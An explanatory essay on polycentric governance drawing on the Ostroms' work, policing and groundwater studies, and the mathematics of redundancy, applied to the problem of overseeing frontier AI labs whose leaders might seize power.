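# Polycentric governance and mutual monitoring without an apex authority

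## The regress of oversight and the idea of many centres

In polycentric governance, several formally independent centres with overlapping powers govern under some shared rules and take account of one another. A centre is a body that can make and act on its own decisions, such as a city council, a court or a regulator. There is no apex authority, a single body with the final say over all the others. Vincent Ostrom (1919–2012) and Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), a married couple who worked together at Indiana University, did most to develop the idea. Vincent wrote about federalism and city government. Elinor studied how people manage the fisheries, forests and irrigation canals they share, and won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 2009.

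The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because it is hard to decide who should control the companies that build it. Suppose the leaders of a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, might use those models to gain power over everyone else. The natural remedy is a government agency that can inspect the lab, stop its work and remove its executives. To overcome leaders who resist, the agency needs expertise, access to the lab's computers and force to back its orders. Its officials could then use the models for their own ends. They also answer to whoever commands the agency, perhaps a president who can replace its head with someone loyal. That president would have power over the lab through the agency, and would also command an army.

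The regress of oversight is the problem that every overseer needs an overseer, so the chain either never ends or ends in someone unchecked. An international body set above the president would only move the problem up a level. The problem is less serious when the overseer's powers are narrow. A body that can only refuse permission to train a model does not gain a model by refusing. The problem is more serious when a body can overrule the lab on everything, because it then holds much the same power that made the lab's leaders frightening. But determined leaders may be hard to restrain with less power than that.

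### Hobbes's sovereign and Ostrom's objection

Thomas Hobbes met a general form of this problem in the seventeenth century and accepted that the final overseer would be unchecked. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) held that a commonwealth without sovereign power is "but a word without substance and cannot stand". *The Meaning of American Federalism* (Ostrom, 1991) sets out the reasoning behind that claim. People with no government each pursue their own good, and where goods are scarce they end up fighting. They can work out rules that would bring peace, most of which come down to not doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. But rules do not enforce themselves, and anyone who keeps them while others cheat becomes prey, so somebody must have the power to enforce them. Hobbes thought that a single body of law needs a single power behind it, so there can be only one sovereign. Since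 the sovereign also makes the law, no human being can enforce it against the sovereign, who answers only to God. Bad rule is punished by rebellion, but rebels who win must then rule by force themselves.

Ostrom agreed that rules need force behind them, and he called government a Faustian bargain in which people use instruments of evil to do good. But he denied that one body must therefore enforce all the rules. He thought a single enforcer would make matters worse, because "the more authority is unified, the more irresponsible it becomes."

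Ostrom's first argument starts from a case that Hobbes allowed, in which the sovereign is an assembly of all the citizens. Such an assembly cannot decide anything until its members agree on who belongs to it, when it meets, how many must attend and how to count votes, so they must agree on those rules before the sovereign exists. At least in this case, the unity of the commonwealth rests on an understanding among the people rather than on the ruler. Ostrom reasoned that people who can agree on that much could also agree to divide the powers of government and make each official answerable to others for a limited trust.

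The second argument, about enforcement, comes closer to the regress. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) asked how a constitution could bind a government when governments enforce the law. Borrowing from Rousseau, he compared a government enforcing a constitution against itself to a person enforcing a contract with himself. Hobbes, and later the jurist John Austin, concluded that no constitution can be enforceable law in a state with one ultimate centre of authority. Ostrom agreed with them about such a state, but he took this to mean that an enforceable constitution requires more than one centre.

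Ostrom found the design in *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in defence of the American constitution. Each branch of government can act on some matters without the other branches' permission and can block their actions on other matters. National and state governments rule the same people concurrently. No government can rewrite the constitution on its own authority. Private individuals can take officials to court, and some citizens must be willing to disobey an unconstitutional order and risk punishment if the courts decide against them. The design includes no specialised guardian of the constitution, and Ostrom thought nobody had yet conceived of a system in which one could do the job.

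These arguments show that Hobbes's conclusion does not follow from his premises, but not that divided power will last. Ostrom acknowledged that setting power against power may produce only stalemate, and that in extreme cases factions may fight for control of the instruments of force. A follower of Hobbes could add that the American states fought a civil war when the two sides accepted no common judge.

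Ostrom's own example of failure comes from the decades after that war, when party bosses in parts of the United States learned to control who stood for office. A boss whose slate of candidates won could dominate the legislature, the executive and the courts together, although they remained formally separate. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or influence disables several supposedly independent checks at once. Reformers responded by changing the electoral rules, above all with primary elections in which dissidents could challenge the bosses' candidates. Ostrom took the episode as proof that polycentric systems need deliberate repair. It also shows that the number of centres in a constitution is a poor guide to how many of them can still act independently.

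### From city government to a general definition

The definition of polycentricity that later writers quote comes from a dispute about city government. Many American reformers around 1960 thought that metropolitan areas had too many overlapping cities, counties and special districts, and too little overall authority. They wanted to merge these governments into larger units, ideally with one dominant centre. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua" and argued that people should study how the existing pattern worked before condemning it. They described that pattern as a polycentric political system, one with "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other".

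Their definition required more than formal independence. They treated whether a region's many governments form a system as a question of fact, to be settled case by case. Governments form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to "central mechanisms" to resolve their conflicts. The phrase "central mechanisms" was a problem because a central mechanism for every conflict looks like an apex authority. When Ostrom reprinted the article in 1991, the phrase read "mediating mechanisms", and elsewhere in the book he explained that centres can also settle conflicts by means that are not central.

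The 1961 article was about supplying parks, policing and clean air at a sensible scale and cost. Its argument does not by itself support claims about restraining people who want to seize power, which rest on Ostrom's later constitutional work. In 1972 Ostrom conceded that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected the general rules under which independent governments deal with each other.

Ostrom took that missing element from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had used the word "polycentric" in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Ostrom learned of Polanyi's use of the word only after the 1961 article had appeared. Polanyi contrasted an order that a superior directs through a chain of command with one in which many people adjust to each other under common rules. His leading example was science, where no authority tells researchers what to discover, yet each builds on or disputes what others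 have published. Paul Aligica and Vlad Tarko explain in *Polycentricity* (2012) that Polanyi credited the success of science to this organisation more than to any fixed method.

Polanyi also extended the idea to markets and courts, but no further. On Ostrom's reading, he assumed that some oligarchy would always hold ultimate governmental authority and maintain the framework in which everyone else could be independent. Ostrom argued instead that government itself can be polycentric. Someone who doubts this can accept everything Polanyi wrote about science and markets and still agree with Hobbes that they flourish only under a sovereign.

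### The tests, and what fails them

Writers in the Ostroms' tradition do not share one definition of polycentricity. Michael McGinnis (2015), in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, complained that researchers therefore cannot agree on which of two systems is more polycentric. His list and the 1961 wording together give five tests of polycentricity.

1. Independent centres: several bodies can make and act on their own decisions, and none can command or abolish the rest at will.
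2. Overlapping powers: the centres have authority over some of the same people, resources or rules, so that more than one of them can respond to the same wrong.
3. Mutual adjustment: each centre changes what it does in the light of what the others do, whether by competing, bargaining, cooperating or blocking.
4. Shared rules: the centres accept some common law or norms about who may do what, including how to change the rules.
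5. Means of settling conflicts: courts, arbitrators or negotiation can end a dispute without giving one centre the final say on everything.

An external auditor, a body outside a lab that tests the lab's models or checks its safety practices, can fail the first test even though it is a separate company. It is hardly a separate centre if the lab pays it, decides what it may see and can drop it after an unwelcome report.

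McGinnis's 2015 definition of polycentric governance left out results, on the ground that nobody can presume an orderly outcome in advance. *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis 2016) added good results to the definition, including a stable social order and protection for individual liberty. The 2015 definition is better for asking whether polycentric governance can restrain anybody, because if a system counts as polycentric only when it works, the answer is yes by definition.

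Ostrom distinguished monocentric from polycentric systems by who controls force. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision structure has the ultimate monopoly on legitimate coercion, while in a polycentric one many officials have limited and fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change the law. A hierarchy with hundreds of offices is still monocentric, even if its head lets them decide a great deal, because the head can take back any power it has delegated. In Ostrom's extreme case, a superior can order one subordinate to destroy another. Real systems mix the two types, so a mainly hierarchical state may still have independent courts.

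Anarchy is harder to distinguish from polycentricity, since it too has many centres and no apex. For Aligica and Tarko, the difference is whether accepted rules exist and function. They count a peaceful anarchy, in which people keep common rules without a monopolist of force, as polycentric, but not a violent one. The absence of a sovereign therefore does not determine whether rival powers will form a peaceful anarchy or a violent one. Hobbes expected violence, and Aligica and Tarko report that studies of stateless societies support him in some cases but not in others.

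A merely fragmented system can pass the first test, and sometimes the second, but fail the rest. For example, three agencies might each license AI models without sharing their findings, each assuming that another is checking for the worst dangers. McGinnis calls the number of centres alone "multiplicity" and treats it as only part of what Ostrom meant by polycentricity.

### Elinor Ostrom's question

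Vincent Ostrom explained how centres might limit each other, but he said less about why anyone would bother to monitor the others. Elinor Ostrom addressed that question in her research on how people who depend on a shared resource govern its use themselves.

She studied common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off and which one person's use depletes for others. A fishery is the standard example. Each boat gains the full value of an extra catch, while the loss of breeding fish falls on everyone, so each crew has a reason to take too much even when all of them can see the stock shrinking. The crews can agree on a limit, but then somebody has to check that they keep to it (monitoring) and penalise those who do not (sanctioning). In mutual monitoring, the parties bound by a rule check each other's compliance, either themselves or through people answerable to them. Graduated sanctions are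 penalties that start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the breach.

Monitoring and punishing use up time, money and goodwill, and everyone benefits from them whether or not they helped. Suppose ten crews share a bay, and a night's patrol costs the crew that does it 500 dollars and saves the fleet 2,000 dollars' worth of fish. The fleet gains 1,500 dollars overall, but the crew on patrol receives only a tenth of the saving, 200 dollars, and so loses 300. Each crew would therefore prefer that another crew do the patrol. This temptation to leave monitoring and punishing to others is the second-order problem, and it can undo a rule that every member of the group supports.

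Elinor Ostrom found communities that had coped with this regress, and she drew from them a set of design principles for lasting institutions. McGinnis points out that in many of her cases, largely the same people made, monitored and enforced the rules and lived off the resource. But he reports that she concluded such self-government was likely to last only within a wider polycentric system, with other venues for making decisions and settling disputes. Such a system can offer state backing, which is a government's power to recognise, enforce or replace an arrangement that its members run themselves.

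Each body of work depends on the other. Vincent Ostrom had written that a polycentric order becomes more viable if its members have incentives to enforce its general rules, but the second-order problem is a reason to expect that they often will not. A village that polices its own canal, in turn, has no defence against a neighbouring power that wants the water unless other centres can step in. The Ostroms applied the idea of many centres at different scales. John Kincaid notes on the Oxford University Press blog that they applied it to irrigation districts and metropolitan areas, and that they rejected the need for a single global institution to protect the environment or manage common resources. Game theorists have taken up the separate question of whether mutual monitoring can end the regress or only make it circular.

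Vincent Ostrom's case for polycentric government depended on no single set of decision makers being able to gain dominance over all the others, and he looked to elections, courts and vetoes to prevent that. In Elinor Ostrom's fisheries, someone who cheats ends the season with more fish, but the other crews can still fine him or shut him out of the harbour. Neither Ostrom was writing about a technology that could let one centre overpower the rest. A frontier lab that broke its agreements might gain, by doing so, the means to ignore every later penalty.

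## How overlapping jurisdictions check one another

The case for overlapping jurisdictions is that a single government may do the work badly or refuse to do it. Metropolitan reformers regarded the overlap as waste, because two governments were paying for work that one could do.

Suppose a factory pours solvent into a river, and the city responsible for stopping it depends on the factory for jobs. If only the city has power over the river, the pollution continues. If a state agency also has power over it, the agency can inspect and fine the factory without the city's permission, and the factory must deceive or win over both governments. Residents whom the city has ignored can complain to the agency or to a court. The agency also learns from complaints where the city has failed, which agency staff might never have discovered on their own.

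Overlap also makes comparison possible. When only one body does a job, neither its staff nor outsiders can easily tell how well another would have done it. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post on military procurement, gives the example of rocket launches. The US Defense Department was paying over $400 million for an average launch, and nobody knew that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost under $100 million until SpaceX offered one.

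Finally, the bodies can contest each other's decisions. The state agency can ask a court to annul the factory's permit, and the city can challenge a fine it thinks unreasonable. This matters for the regress of oversight because the agency that restrains the factory can itself be challenged.

Overlapping boundaries alone do not create these checks. In 1972 Vincent Ostrom set three conditions for a region with many governments to perform efficiently: the size of each government should suit the problems it handles, governments should be able to cooperate on joint work, and they should have some way to settle conflicts with one another. In the river example, the agency also needs its own staff and legal powers, and neither the city nor the factory must control the court.

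### Police departments in and around American cities

Elinor Ostrom tested the reformers' claims about policing. In 1970 Indianapolis merged much of its government with that of the surrounding county, but several small towns inside the county kept their own police. Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution* calls this a natural experiment. In work published in 1973, Ostrom and the political scientist Gordon Whitaker matched three of these towns with three similar adjoining neighbourhoods that relied on the much larger Indianapolis department. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how quickly the police came and how well the police did their jobs. The small departments generally did as well as the Indianapolis department or better.

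Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, similarly compared policing in Black neighbourhoods by Chicago's large department and by two neighbourhood-sized departments. Shareable's *What Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom's early work tells us* reports that residents of the small cities received the same or better service, even though Chicago spent far more. Ostrom's team then examined a 1966 survey of 2,000 residents in 109 cities. Larger cities spent more, but residents did not rate services more highly where spending was higher. The website GEO describes a further replication in St. Louis, where residents thought less of the police in places with bigger, more expensive departments.

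These comparisons count against the claim that merging departments improves service, but they are about size more than overlap. A small department may do better because its officers know the residents, whether or not another department also has jurisdiction there. The measures also depend heavily on residents' perceptions, and people in a small town may be easier to please.

*Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Elinor Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) examined overlap in metropolitan policing. National commissions and other bodies had proposed cutting the number of metropolitan police agencies by as much as 90 percent, without citing evidence that it would help. The researchers sampled 80 areas in 31 states from 200 metropolitan areas that had fewer than 1.5 million people and did not cross a state line. They counted 1,454 agencies in the sample that carried out patrol, traffic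 control or criminal investigation.

The median patrol agency had ten sworn officers, and only 8 percent of the 1,454 agencies did their own laboratory analysis. Agencies could stay small because larger or specialised ones supplied laboratories, training and jails. Small departments also put a larger share of their officers on the street. At ten in the evening, typical municipal departments with between 5 and 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of them on patrol, while those with more than 150 had about an eighth.

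Agencies with power over the same streets had usually divided the work. Some town police patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight, and the county sheriff covered the town for the rest of the night. State police often took the freeways and left other roads to local officers. Detectives from different agencies more often planned their work together. After accounting for these arrangements, the researchers found negligible duplication.

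That answers the objection that overlap is wasteful, but it weakens the study as evidence that overlap restrains anyone. A sheriff who patrols only when the town police are off duty does not see how they behave. The study is better evidence that agencies back one another up. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, and half of those that both gave and received it had signed no formal agreement to do so.

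Later experience with policing was less encouraging. In *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015) report that community policing, once widespread, was generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable. They attribute the failures to strategic interaction between federal, state and local law enforcement. If they are right, overlapping jurisdictions can do harm by giving a local department reasons to attend to other agencies instead of its residents.

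### Groundwater in southern California

Groundwater provides a harder test, because the parties had strong reasons to keep taking too much and several of them were cities. Around Los Angeles, cities, water companies and factories pump from underground basins. By the 1940s they were taking more from several basins than rain and rivers put back. Near the coast, falling water levels let in seawater, and the salt ruined wells. Legal rights were uncertain, and a longer record of heavy pumping could support a larger claim, so each party had a reason to keep pumping until the rights were settled. Elinor Ostrom wrote her doctoral thesis (1965) on one of these basins, West Basin, and returned to the subject in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

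The inland Raymond Basin provided the model for a settlement. In 1937 the city of Pasadena sued the neighbouring city of Alhambra and about thirty other pumpers. The judge asked state engineers to work out how much water the basin could safely yield each year, so all sides had the same facts. All but one of the main parties then agreed to cut their pumping in proportion to past use, and in 1944 the court made the cuts binding on everyone. The holdout, a water company, appealed, but the California Supreme Court largely upheld the judgment in 1949.

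Three of West Basin's roughly 500 groundwater pumpers sued the rest in 1945, and the court gave its final judgment in 1961. No single body manages the basin. A state agency acted as "watermaster", recording how much each party pumped and reporting it every year to the court and all the other parties. Voters created a separate district that taxes pumping to pay for refilling the basin, and the county's flood control district injects fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

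The pumpers negotiated the shares in these settlements themselves, while the courts bound the holdouts and remained open to later complaints. If the courts could not have bound holdouts, any pumper could have refused to sign and still used the water the others saved. Throughout, the pumpers expected to have to obey the state's orders.

William Blomquist widened the comparison to eight basins in *Dividing the Waters* (1992). In Orange County, a local district achieved a similar result without a court dividing up the water, by taxing pumping and buying water to refill the basin. Along the Mojave River, attempts to organise had failed by the time he wrote, although users there had access to the same state law and courts. Having many centres of authority available was therefore not enough to produce restraint.

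Restraint was easier in the successful cases than it would be for a frontier lab, for two reasons. First, pumpers who cut back could buy imported water from another public agency, so they lost money but kept their supply. Second, the courts could work slowly without losing their authority. Salt spread through the coastal wells during the sixteen years of the West Basin case, but pumping too much during that time did not give any city the power to defy the judge.

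### The arithmetic of redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for overlap in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He borrowed from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it contains enough spare ones. In the passage that Acquisition Talk reproduces, Landau stresses that redundancy can cost little, because adding spares one at a time reduces the chance of failure geometrically.

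Suppose that *n* bodies look for the same breach of a rule, that any one of them can stop the breach if it notices, and that each misses it with probability *p*. If their failures are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is *pⁿ*. With *p* at 10 percent, one body misses one breach in 10, two together miss one in 100, and three miss one in 1,000. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems*, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, applies the same figures to a car with one, two or three separate brake circuits.

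The result depends on independence. Suppose that in 5 percent of cases a common-cause failure disables all three bodies at once, perhaps because one president has appointed loyalists to head each of them. In the other 95 percent they work independently, as before. If *c* is the probability of the common cause, the probability that everyone misses the breach is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095.

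The three bodies now miss about one breach in 20 instead of one in 1,000. Adding a fourth would lower the miss rate only from 5.10 to 5.01 percent, and no number of further bodies could bring it below 5 percent. Reducing the probability of the common cause from 5 to 2 percent would lower the miss rate to 2.1 percent with the original three. Once a few checks exist, making them more independent is usually better than adding more.

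Independence is harder to achieve against people than against accidents, because people can look for a weakness that all the safeguards share. Matthew Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) makes this point about nuclear sites, where security systems must defend against intelligent attackers who may think of methods the designers did not anticipate. Similarly, if three external auditors use the same test for dangerous abilities, a lab's leaders need to find only one way to pass it.

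### More vetoes block more good decisions

The calculation so far assumes that each body can stop a breach alone. A body with that power can also block a harmless proposal by mistake, and each added body makes such a mistake more likely. If each of three bodies independently objects to 10 percent of harmless proposals, a harmless proposal passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. With ten bodies, the probability falls to about 35 percent.

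Requiring more than one objection reduces these mistakes but lets more breaches through. The table assumes three independent bodies, each of which misses 10 percent of breaches and wrongly objects to 10 percent of permitted actions.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous proposals that get through | Harmless proposals blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
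| All three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Whether one objection or two should be needed to block a proposal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common dangerous proposals are. Suppose 10 proposals in every 100 are dangerous. Compared with a rule that requires two objections, a single veto blocks about 22 more harmless proposals and lets through 0.27 fewer dangerous ones. The single veto is justified only if missing a dangerous proposal does at least 81 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. A plan that could give a lab's leaders lasting control over a country would easily meet that threshold, because nobody could correct the mistake later, but a routine software update would not. A constitution can therefore reserve single vetoes for a few kinds of decision, or let one body impose a short pause and require a second to extend it.

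### When extra guards lower security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure, and he described three ways redundancy backfires.

An extra component can introduce a new common-cause failure. Sagan gives the example of a jet engine, which can keep an aircraft flying if the others fail but can also catch fire and destroy them all. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and that the aircraft can fly on one engine. An aircraft with one engine then crashes on 10 flights in 10,000, one with two engines on about 8, and one with three on about 12. Three engines are therefore more dangerous than one. Similarly, an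 extra guard can turn out to be working for the attackers.

Sagan called the second problem social shirking. Unlike engines, guards can know that they have colleagues, and may leave the work to them. In the numbers Bunn gives for Sagan's model, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If a single alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent and six stop none.

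The third problem is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the two rubber rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. According to the extracts in Farnam Street, four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Sagan's reading of their motives is open to dispute, since others have blamed pressure to launch or the gradual acceptance of risk at NASA. Whatever their motives, the second ring gave no protection because the cold disabled both.

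Overseers can shirk, just as guards can. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Donald Norman (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure. One crash isn't enough to establish that, because nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have caught the fault.

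*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested the logic of Sagan's argument in a computer simulation. In the model, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. Security improves at first, then falls as infiltrators join among the new recruits. The managers respond by hiring still more guards until the budget runs out. Shirking made the system inefficient and worsened the effect of infiltration. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left less margin for when infiltrators arrived. The simulation shows which of Sagan's assumptions make the system backfire, but it contains no data about real guards.

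Bunn replied that the result of Sagan's model depends mostly on the numbers used. If each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, instead of 15 percentage points, protection rises to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5 percent, protection approaches 100 percent. There was no public data on which curve was right. Bunn thought Sagan's was the least plausible, since many sites employ large forces and the people who run them evidently do not expect effectiveness to collapse at six guards.

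He added that guards can be braver and more honest when there are more of them. Guards at some American power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for every critical task, so that a traitor cannot act alone. Similarly, a regulator facing a rich company might be more willing to act if it expected courts and other agencies to support it.

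*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Michael Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose how hard to work and have their own policy aims. In the model, redundancy can help a political leader when none of the agencies shares the leader's aims. But agencies that can rely on each other's efforts may together achieve less than one would alone. Rules can reduce that risk by making each agency individually accountable for a task. For example, three inspectors who must each publish a report have less room to shirk than three who sign a joint one.

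### Gridlock, blame and domination

In *When Is Polycentric Governance Sustainable?* (2020), Michael McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel, who work in the Ostroms' tradition, examine dysfunctions of polycentric systems such as gridlock, blame shifting, forum shopping and domination by one centre.

Vetoes can cause gridlock, which is worse when bodies object to gain an advantage than when they object by mistake. Forum shopping, or taking a case to whichever authority is likely to give the desired answer, is hard to eliminate because it uses the same freedom that lets an ignored resident appeal elsewhere. The harm depends on how the authorities' decisions combine. A company that needs permission from only one of several regulators will choose the most lenient. Requiring permission from all of them removes the benefit of finding a lenient one but exposes the company to more vetoes.

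Blame shifting arises because overlap obscures who was supposed to act. McGinnis acknowledged in 2016 that citizens in a complex system may be unable to tell which official is responsible for a bad outcome, which makes that official harder to remove. The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, is an example. In 2014 the city, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, began drawing its water from a corrosive river. State officials did not require the treatment that would have stopped lead leaching from the pipes. Staff at the federal environmental agency had raised concerns by mid-2015, but the agency issued no emergency order until January 2016. State and federal officials later blamed each other.

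Three levels of government had power over Flint's water, and for more than a year none used it to protect the residents. The breakthrough came when university engineers and a local paediatrician, independent of all three, published their own measurements of lead in the water and in children's blood. Defenders of overlap can fairly count them as further independent checks, although they could only publish their findings, and did so after children had already drunk the water.

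Overlap may also exist for reasons unconnected with safety. Michael Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, notes that more than a dozen American federal agencies share responsibility for food safety and that the government runs 82 programmes to improve teacher quality. He attributes such duplication mainly to congressional committees, which create and protect programmes to keep control of a subject. Members of Congress seldom consider whether a second programme would catch the failures of the first. The existence of several agencies is therefore poor evidence that anyone arranged for them to check each other.

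McGinnis lists inequality between centres and a bias towards incremental change among the usual failings of polycentric systems. He defends these systems on the grounds that even imperfect ones leave people with several ways to seek improvement. He also expects the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks of complexity more often than sceptics suppose, though this is not a measured result. A fair test would compare overlapping bodies with a real single authority, which can also delay, shirk and hide its mistakes. Baldwin et al. (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, call for research on how polycentric systems change over time, including how their results affect the way they operate.

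McGinnis's defence is weakest against domination. Gridlock and blame shifting leave the centres in place, so voters, courts or rival agencies can still try to repair the system. But a centre that controls the others' appointments, money or information also controls the bodies that would have to make the repairs.

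## How users of a shared resource watch each other

People who share a canal or a pasture can see much of what their neighbours take, so they do not need an official to tell them. But the second-order problem gives each of them a reason to leave the watching to others. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom asked why some communities had nevertheless kept watch for centuries.

Economists could already explain monitoring in firms and states, where an owner who keeps the profits or a ruler who keeps the surplus from taxes gains by checking on everyone else. Farmers who share a canal have no such person above them, but they still need monitoring. Without it, nobody will believe a promise to take less water, and there is no point in writing rules that nobody will promise to keep.

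Ostrom looked for answers in case studies by historians, anthropologists and other field researchers. For her main chapter on successful institutions, she chose irrigation systems, forests and mountain pastures in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

### Waiting for water in Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, Spain, use water from the Turia river to grow vegetables in a dry climate. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two of its canals met in a monastery to approve written rules on who had rights to the water, how to share it in dry years and what fines to charge. Many of the customs behind those rules predated the meeting.

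When water is short, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm along each side canal in a fixed order. A farmer whose turn has come opens his gate and takes what his crops need, but he may not waste any. Nobody knows exactly when his turn will come, because that depends on the flow and on how much the farmers ahead of him use. Anyone who is not ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. As his turn approaches, a farmer therefore works in the fields nearest the canal, where he can easily see what the farmer ahead of him is doing.

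In nearby Murcia and Orihuela, each farmer's turn to irrigate lasts for a fixed time, so it is even easier to tell when someone has overrun. The farmer whose turn is ending would like a few more minutes, and the next would like to start a few minutes early. Both are already there for their turns, so each can stop the other without making a special trip.

Valencia's farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals. An elected official called a syndic, who must farm land on the canal, supervises them. A farmer can take a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. Its judges are the syndics of seven canals, but the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

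Castellón, a nearby district that ran its canals in much the same way, kept books of fines. The historian Thomas Glick studied the books, which list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers started the rest. Ostrom used these records to estimate how often people stole water. Castellón had roughly 1,000 irrigators, and if the water took two weeks to go round, each had about 25 chances a year to take some illegally. That makes 25,000 chances a year, and about 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8 percent. If the guards missed three of every four thefts, the true rate would still have been only 3.2 percent.

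Nobody knows how many thefts the guards missed, and a guard who took a bribe would not have recorded the theft. But the low rate of recorded thefts is hard to explain by fear of the fines, which were usually a few pennies at most, when stolen water could save a season's crop in a drought.

### Counting cows in Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Its families own their gardens and grain fields privately but share the high pastures where their cattle spend the summer. A regulation of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter.

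The villagers can enforce this rule with little effort because of how they share the cheese. All the cows go up together in the care of a few herdsmen, and someone counts them straight away, since each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. A family that sends one cow too many can hide it only by giving up the cheese it would earn for that cow. The local official who imposed fines could keep half of the money, so he also had a reason to count carefully.

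Törbel's rules for timber work in a similar way. The village forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Teams of households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks, and a lottery assigns each household a stack. No team gains by making one stack bigger, because its members do not know who will get it. No one may cut trees at any other time, so anyone who does is plainly breaking the rule. If households could instead take a fair amount of wood whenever they liked, somebody would have to measure every load.

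Rules that are easy to check can be badly suited to a particular year. Several Japanese villages opened their common forests only on set days and sent out "detectives", often on horseback, to catch intruders. A former detective from the village of Hirano told the political scientist Margaret McKean that he once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the opening day. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late to save the crop. The village still penalised them, but only by having them make a donation to the local school.

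### When watching pays

In these examples, the rules lower the cost of watching or give the benefit to the person best placed to watch. A simple condition shows how the two combine. Let *q* be the probability that a breach is taking place, *d* the probability that a look will detect it, *b* the watcher's own gain from detecting it and *k* the cost of looking. Watching pays if

*q* × *d* × *b* > *k*.

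Suppose farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, and each would overrun one turn in ten if nobody watched. A farmer who checks on the one before him catches four overruns in five, and stopping one saves him 50 dollars' worth of water. The expected benefit of a check is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 × 50, or 4 dollars. He is already waiting by the canal, so checking costs him perhaps 50 cents, and he does it. He would stay at home if he had to give up 10 dollars' worth of work to walk over from the village.

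A farmer at the far end of the canal might lose only 1 dollar from the same overrun. His expected benefit from checking is then 8 cents, which doesn't justify even a check that costs him 50 cents. A reward can make checking worthwhile, and in Castellón the accuser was entitled to a third of the fine. With a fine of 30 dollars, the distant farmer would gain 11 dollars from a detected breach instead of 1, and his expected benefit would rise to 88 cents. Rewards also tempt people to make false accusations, which is one reason a system that uses rewards needs a court. The actual fines in Castellón were so small that the money was probably a minor motive. Ostrom adds that people who caught offenders gained standing in the community, while hired guards who were caught slacking could lose their jobs.

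The condition also shows why watching may never end cheating. As overruns become rarer, a farmer is less likely to catch one by looking. In the example, once the rate falls below 1.25 percent, even the farmer next in line no longer gains 50 cents by looking. If he stops, the overruns return. A far-sighted farmer would therefore compare the cost of looking with the overruns he would suffer if his neighbour knew he had stopped, not just with the few that still occur. Ostrom and the biologist Franz Weissing modelled irrigators who choose whether to steal and whether to watch for thieves. They found no single stable outcome. The amounts of stealing and watching depended on the number of farmers, the cost of monitoring, the gain from theft, the punishment and the reward.

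### Conditional commitment

Ostrom argued that a patrol that finds nobody breaking the rules is valuable because the person on patrol learns that the others are keeping their word. Earlier theories had treated such a patrol as wasted effort. Knowing that others are complying matters to people who will follow a rule only if most others do too. Ostrom summarised this conditional commitment as "I will if you will", with an exception for dire emergencies. It is risky for someone who cannot see what the others are doing, because he may be the only one going without water.

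Reassurance therefore counts as a benefit of watching. If it is worth *v* to the watcher, watching is worthwhile when *q* × *d* × *b* + *v* > *k*. The distant farmer, who expected only 8 cents from catching an overrun and had no prospect of a reward, will look if reassurance is worth more than 42 cents to him.

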